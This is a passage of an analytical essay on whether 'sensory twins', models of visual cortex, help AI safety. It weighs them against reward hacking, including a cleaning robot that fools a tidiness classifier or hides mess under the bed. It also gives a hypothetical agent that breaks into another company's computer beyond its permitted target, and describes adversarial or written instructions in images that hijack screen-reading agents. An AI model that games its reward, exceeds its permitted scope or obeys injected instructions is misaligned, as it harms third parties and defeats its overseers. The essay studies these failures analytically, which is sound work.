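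Some evidence supports the theory. The essay cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if many specific instructions evolved there while the cortex evolved to learn. Another laboratory identified hypothalamic circuits that make mice seek company after isolation. But the essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details, and some evolutionary psychologists believe the cortex has much more innate structure than Byrnes thinks.

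The theory may also be irrelevant to the AI systems that developers actually build. Byrnes expects future AI to have a brain-like design, with separate learning and steering parts. He concedes that if large language models are enough, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. The objection to sensory twins still applies, because Byrnes's critics don't place the source of human values in V4 either, and a language model's goals come from its training, not from anything resembling visual cortex.

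Byrnes does give cortex a role in motivation. People feel shame in front of a colleague they admire, but the steering subsystem can't contain the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain has *thought assessors*, learned circuits that use activity in the learning subsystem to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a baby has an innate reaction to angry faces. An assessor might learn to predict this reaction from a frown, then from a tone of voice, and decades later from a curt email. What the adult finds upsetting would then depend on learned concepts as well as the innate reaction.

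Songbirds are a well-studied example of learned content shaping reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Mineault and colleagues describe how the young bird's dopamine neurons fire more when a note sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. Cortical areas involved in learning the older bird's song compute this evaluation and pass it to the reward circuits. A good model of those areas would therefore contain part of the standard by which the bird judges its own singing. It would not explain why the bird wants to match the song, or why the error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate, as Asterisk notes they are.

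### Good goals need good perception

The simplest defence of the roadmap is that it lists sensory twins only under robustness, so it doesn't overclaim. But this doesn't show that robustness matters enough to justify the effort.

A better reply is that an agent relies on perception to act on its goals. In the simple model, an error in ŝ can cause harm even when U is exactly right. A delivery robot whose highest priority is never hitting anyone can still hit a person it has mistaken for a shadow.

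How much harm better vision could prevent depends on how often poor vision causes it. Suppose a fleet of robots injures 12 people a year, 9 because the robots failed to recognise them and 3 because the robots had learned to value speed too highly. Perfect vision could prevent at most 9 of the injuries. If the numbers were reversed, it could prevent at most 3.

Perception can also affect what an agent learns to pursue. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever an image classifier labels camera images of the room as tidy. If an odd arrangement of cushions makes the classifier label an untidy room as tidy, training will favour that arrangement. The robot has in effect found an adversarial example for its own reward. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. The roadmap treats reward hacking as a specification problem,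 so robust vision could help with specification too.

But the robot could also push the mess under the bed. The classifier would correctly identify everything in the picture, and a person looking through the same camera would also be fooled. Human-like vision would prevent the trick with the cushions but not this one. More capable systems are likely to find more tricks like this, because hiding a problem works on any observer, however good its eyesight.

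Human-like vision would also do little to stop AI systems from misreading instructions, a problem the roadmap raises. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a system might lack, for example, an understanding of causality, context and social norms. A twin of IT might help a robot agree with its owner about which object is the cup, but it wouldn't help the robot understand that a guest is still using it.

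### Traces of reward in visual cortex

Attention and expected reward can change how strongly neurons in visual cortex respond, so recordings of these neurons might contain some information about what an animal values.

That information is hard to interpret. Suppose a V4 neuron fires 10 spikes when a monkey sees a red disc, and 14 once the monkey has learned that the disc signals juice. A twin trained on the later recordings could reproduce the extra 4 spikes. But the neuron might also fire 14 spikes if the disc signalled an unpleasant puff of air, or if the monkey only had to watch the disc for a change in colour. The extra spikes, which result from a process elsewhere in the brain, would show that the disc matters to the monkey, but not whether the monkey wants it or why.

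The recordings used to build current twins contain little even of this, because no picture mattered more to the animals than any other. Wang and colleagues' twin takes pupil size and running speed as inputs, but a mouse's pupils can widen from either excitement or fear.

Researchers who want to measure reward would do better to record from the circuits that compute it. Many dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, which is roughly the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the standard model of this kind of learning, the error is

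δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the future rewards the animal expects before and after the event, and γ is a discount for delay. If researchers can measure δ and estimate V, they can solve for r. Suppose a thirsty animal takes a drink. Its expected future reward falls from 5 to 3, the dopamine neurons signal an error of 4, and γ is 1. The reward from the drink was then 4 + 5 − 3, or 6.

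Mineault and colleagues suggest this method in their proposal to infer the brain's reward functions, but they also explain why it would be difficult. Dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals, and the reward for the same event changes over time. For example, water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but barely rewarding once it has drunk enough. The reward r is also unlikely to be a single number. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each responding to a different combination of the fly's internal state and its surroundings.

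A sensory twin could support such a study by estimating what the animal perceived just before each reward. But a model that receives only a film, eye position, pupil size and running speed has no input for thirst, so it couldn't represent how thirst changes the value of water.

### A component of a whole animal

Sensory twins may also be a step towards models that include motives. The roadmap's method for building an embodied twin starts with an existing sensory twin. Researchers would then train a network to predict the animal's neural activity and behaviour, give it a simulated body, and refine it in a virtual environment.

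Part of the appeal comes from an older argument about detailed simulations of people. As Mineault and colleagues recount, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons in 2014 why such simulations might be a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives. People already have experience understanding one another, a simulated person should have human values, and the enormous investment required would give the world time to prepare. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. For example, human motives include aggression and the desire for power, and people might not understand a simulated mind that ran much faster than their own. They respond that simulations need only be safer than other kinds of advanced AI, not perfectly safe.

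In this plan the sensory twin supplies only the vision, and the motives have to come from imitating behaviour. Imitation might reproduce the behaviour without the motives behind it. A network trained on recordings of a mouse could learn that the mouse stops eating after about ten minutes, when it actually stops because its stomach is full. Both explanations fit the recordings equally well until someone gives the mouse smaller pellets, so that it takes longer to fill up. Sensory twins have the same problem with unfamiliar images, but it is much easier to check a prediction about a V4 neuron than an explanation of why an animal acts.

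The methods used to build sensory twins may be more useful here than the twins themselves. A commenter on Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), a post about mapping the brain's wiring, suggests combining wiring diagrams with computational models to study how mice are capable of empathy. The commenter cites the mouse twin fitted to the MICrONS data as an example of what is now feasible.

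Researchers could in principle build a twin of the hypothalamus in a similar way, but it would be much harder. The hypothalamus lies at the base of the brain, too deep for ordinary two-photon imaging through a window in the skull. Its inputs include hormones, body temperature and the presence of other animals. Experimenters can't test a mouse in thousands of combinations of hunger, loneliness and cold as easily as they can show a macaque thousands of pictures in a session.

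### Which failures are perceptual?

An AI agent can do harm even when it perceives everything correctly. Sensory twins would be more valuable than the objection suggests if most agent failures came from misperception.

Suppose developers test an agent's hacking skills and tell it to attack only one practice server. The agent works out that another company's computer holds the answers to the test, and breaks into that computer instead. It has read its instructions and its screen correctly, so better perception would not stop it. It ignores the limits it was given because its training has made it put a high score first.

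A variation on this case is more ambiguous. Suppose the developers misconfigure the test so that the agent can reach a real company's network, and the agent breaks in because it thinks the company is part of the exercise. The error is then in ŝ, the agent's estimate of the situation, and its goals may be acceptable. But the error is about what is real and what is permitted, and modeling visual cortex doesn't obviously help with that either.

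Both examples involve an agent that works mainly with text and code. Accidents with self-driving cars or warehouse robots would probably include many more perceptual errors, and robust vision would matter much more for those systems.

Of the safety problems that AI agents raise, sensory twins are most relevant to manipulated images. Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker could alter a picture on a web page so slightly that a person would see no difference, but the agent would misread it and take a harmful action. This is an ordinary adversarial example with worse consequences, because the agent can act on its mistake. A more robust visual system should make such attacks harder, whether the robustness comes from neural data or from adversarial training.

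The attacker could instead write an instruction in plain sight in the picture. Mineault and colleagues mention text-based attacks on vision-language models as an example of a fault that interpretability might reveal. An agent that follows the instruction has read it correctly but wrongly treats it as a command from its user. Sharper vision could make this worse, since the agent could read smaller or fainter text.

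### Would it mainly make AI more capable?

Some critics worry instead that learning how the brain works could do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Nearly everyone who builds robots, cars or drones would like better computer vision, and the Stanford researchers who lead the Enigma Project say they hope their model will inspire more efficient versions of it.

The usual test is *differential progress*, or whether research advances safety faster than it advances capability. *Confusion about neuroscience cognitive science as a danger*, a LessWrong post, applies this test to brain research. It distinguishes properties of the brain that developers would have to choose to build in, such as social instincts, from those that any intelligent agent would need anyway. Robust vision looks like the second kind, and companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue it. Sensory twins might therefore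 bring it sooner without making much difference to whether advanced AI eventually has it. The post argues that properties of this kind are still worth studying, since they may indicate what future AI systems will be like.

Byrnes cares most about the order of discoveries. He wants neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally long before. Otherwise, he argues, people will have learning algorithms powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to give them a drive such as compassion. He thinks neuroscience is going in exactly the wrong order, because almost all of the best algorithm-minded researchers work on the cortex and other learning areas. Sensory twins attract more of these researchers to the cortex.

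However, Byrnes also makes a distinction that favours twins. He expects better wiring diagrams of the cortex to reveal little about its learning algorithm, because they mostly record what the brain has already learned, as the weights of a trained network do. He therefore thinks connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, is good for safety overall. It would help a lot with understanding the hypothalamus, whose circuits are specific and largely innate, and only slightly with the cortex. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is much more pessimistic about brain research in general, but also suggests that connectomics may be an exception, because it doesn't try to reverse-engineer how the brain learns.

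A sensory twin imitates the responses of a cortex that has finished most of its learning, and researchers train it with standard machine learning methods that need not resemble the brain's. It would therefore reveal little about how a brain learns so much from so few examples.

Mineault and colleagues also hope to use twins to find the *inductive biases* behind robust perception, the built-in assumptions that lead a brain to generalise well from limited experience. An engineer who knew these biases could probably train better vision systems on less data, so the discovery that most improves robustness might also be the one that most improves capability.

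Building twins has already had one side effect of this kind. In Stanford's interview about its computing cluster, the Enigma researchers say that the training algorithms they developed for their brain models set a speed record on the nanoGPT benchmark, which measures how quickly a small language model can be trained. One record makes little difference to the field, but the project has not yet made any AI system safer.

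The roadmap responds to the worry about capability with a general preference for approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. It calls this a promising niche for neuroscience, which has historically done more for capability. It also acknowledges that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk. But its evaluation of sensory twins covers feasibility and robustness without estimating the effect on capability, so it isn't clear that the proposal meets the roadmap's own standard.

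The worry is not urgent yet, because networks trained to match cortical responses are still much less robust than adversarially trained ones, so companies have little reason to adopt them. If that changed, researchers could compare how much a brain-derived method improves accuracy under attack with how much it improves ordinary accuracy and training speed. A method that added 10 points to accuracy under attack and 1 point to ordinary accuracy would mostly be improving robustness. Even then, the benefit would depend on who used it, since making an autonomous weapon impossible to fool would make it safer for its owner but not for its targets.
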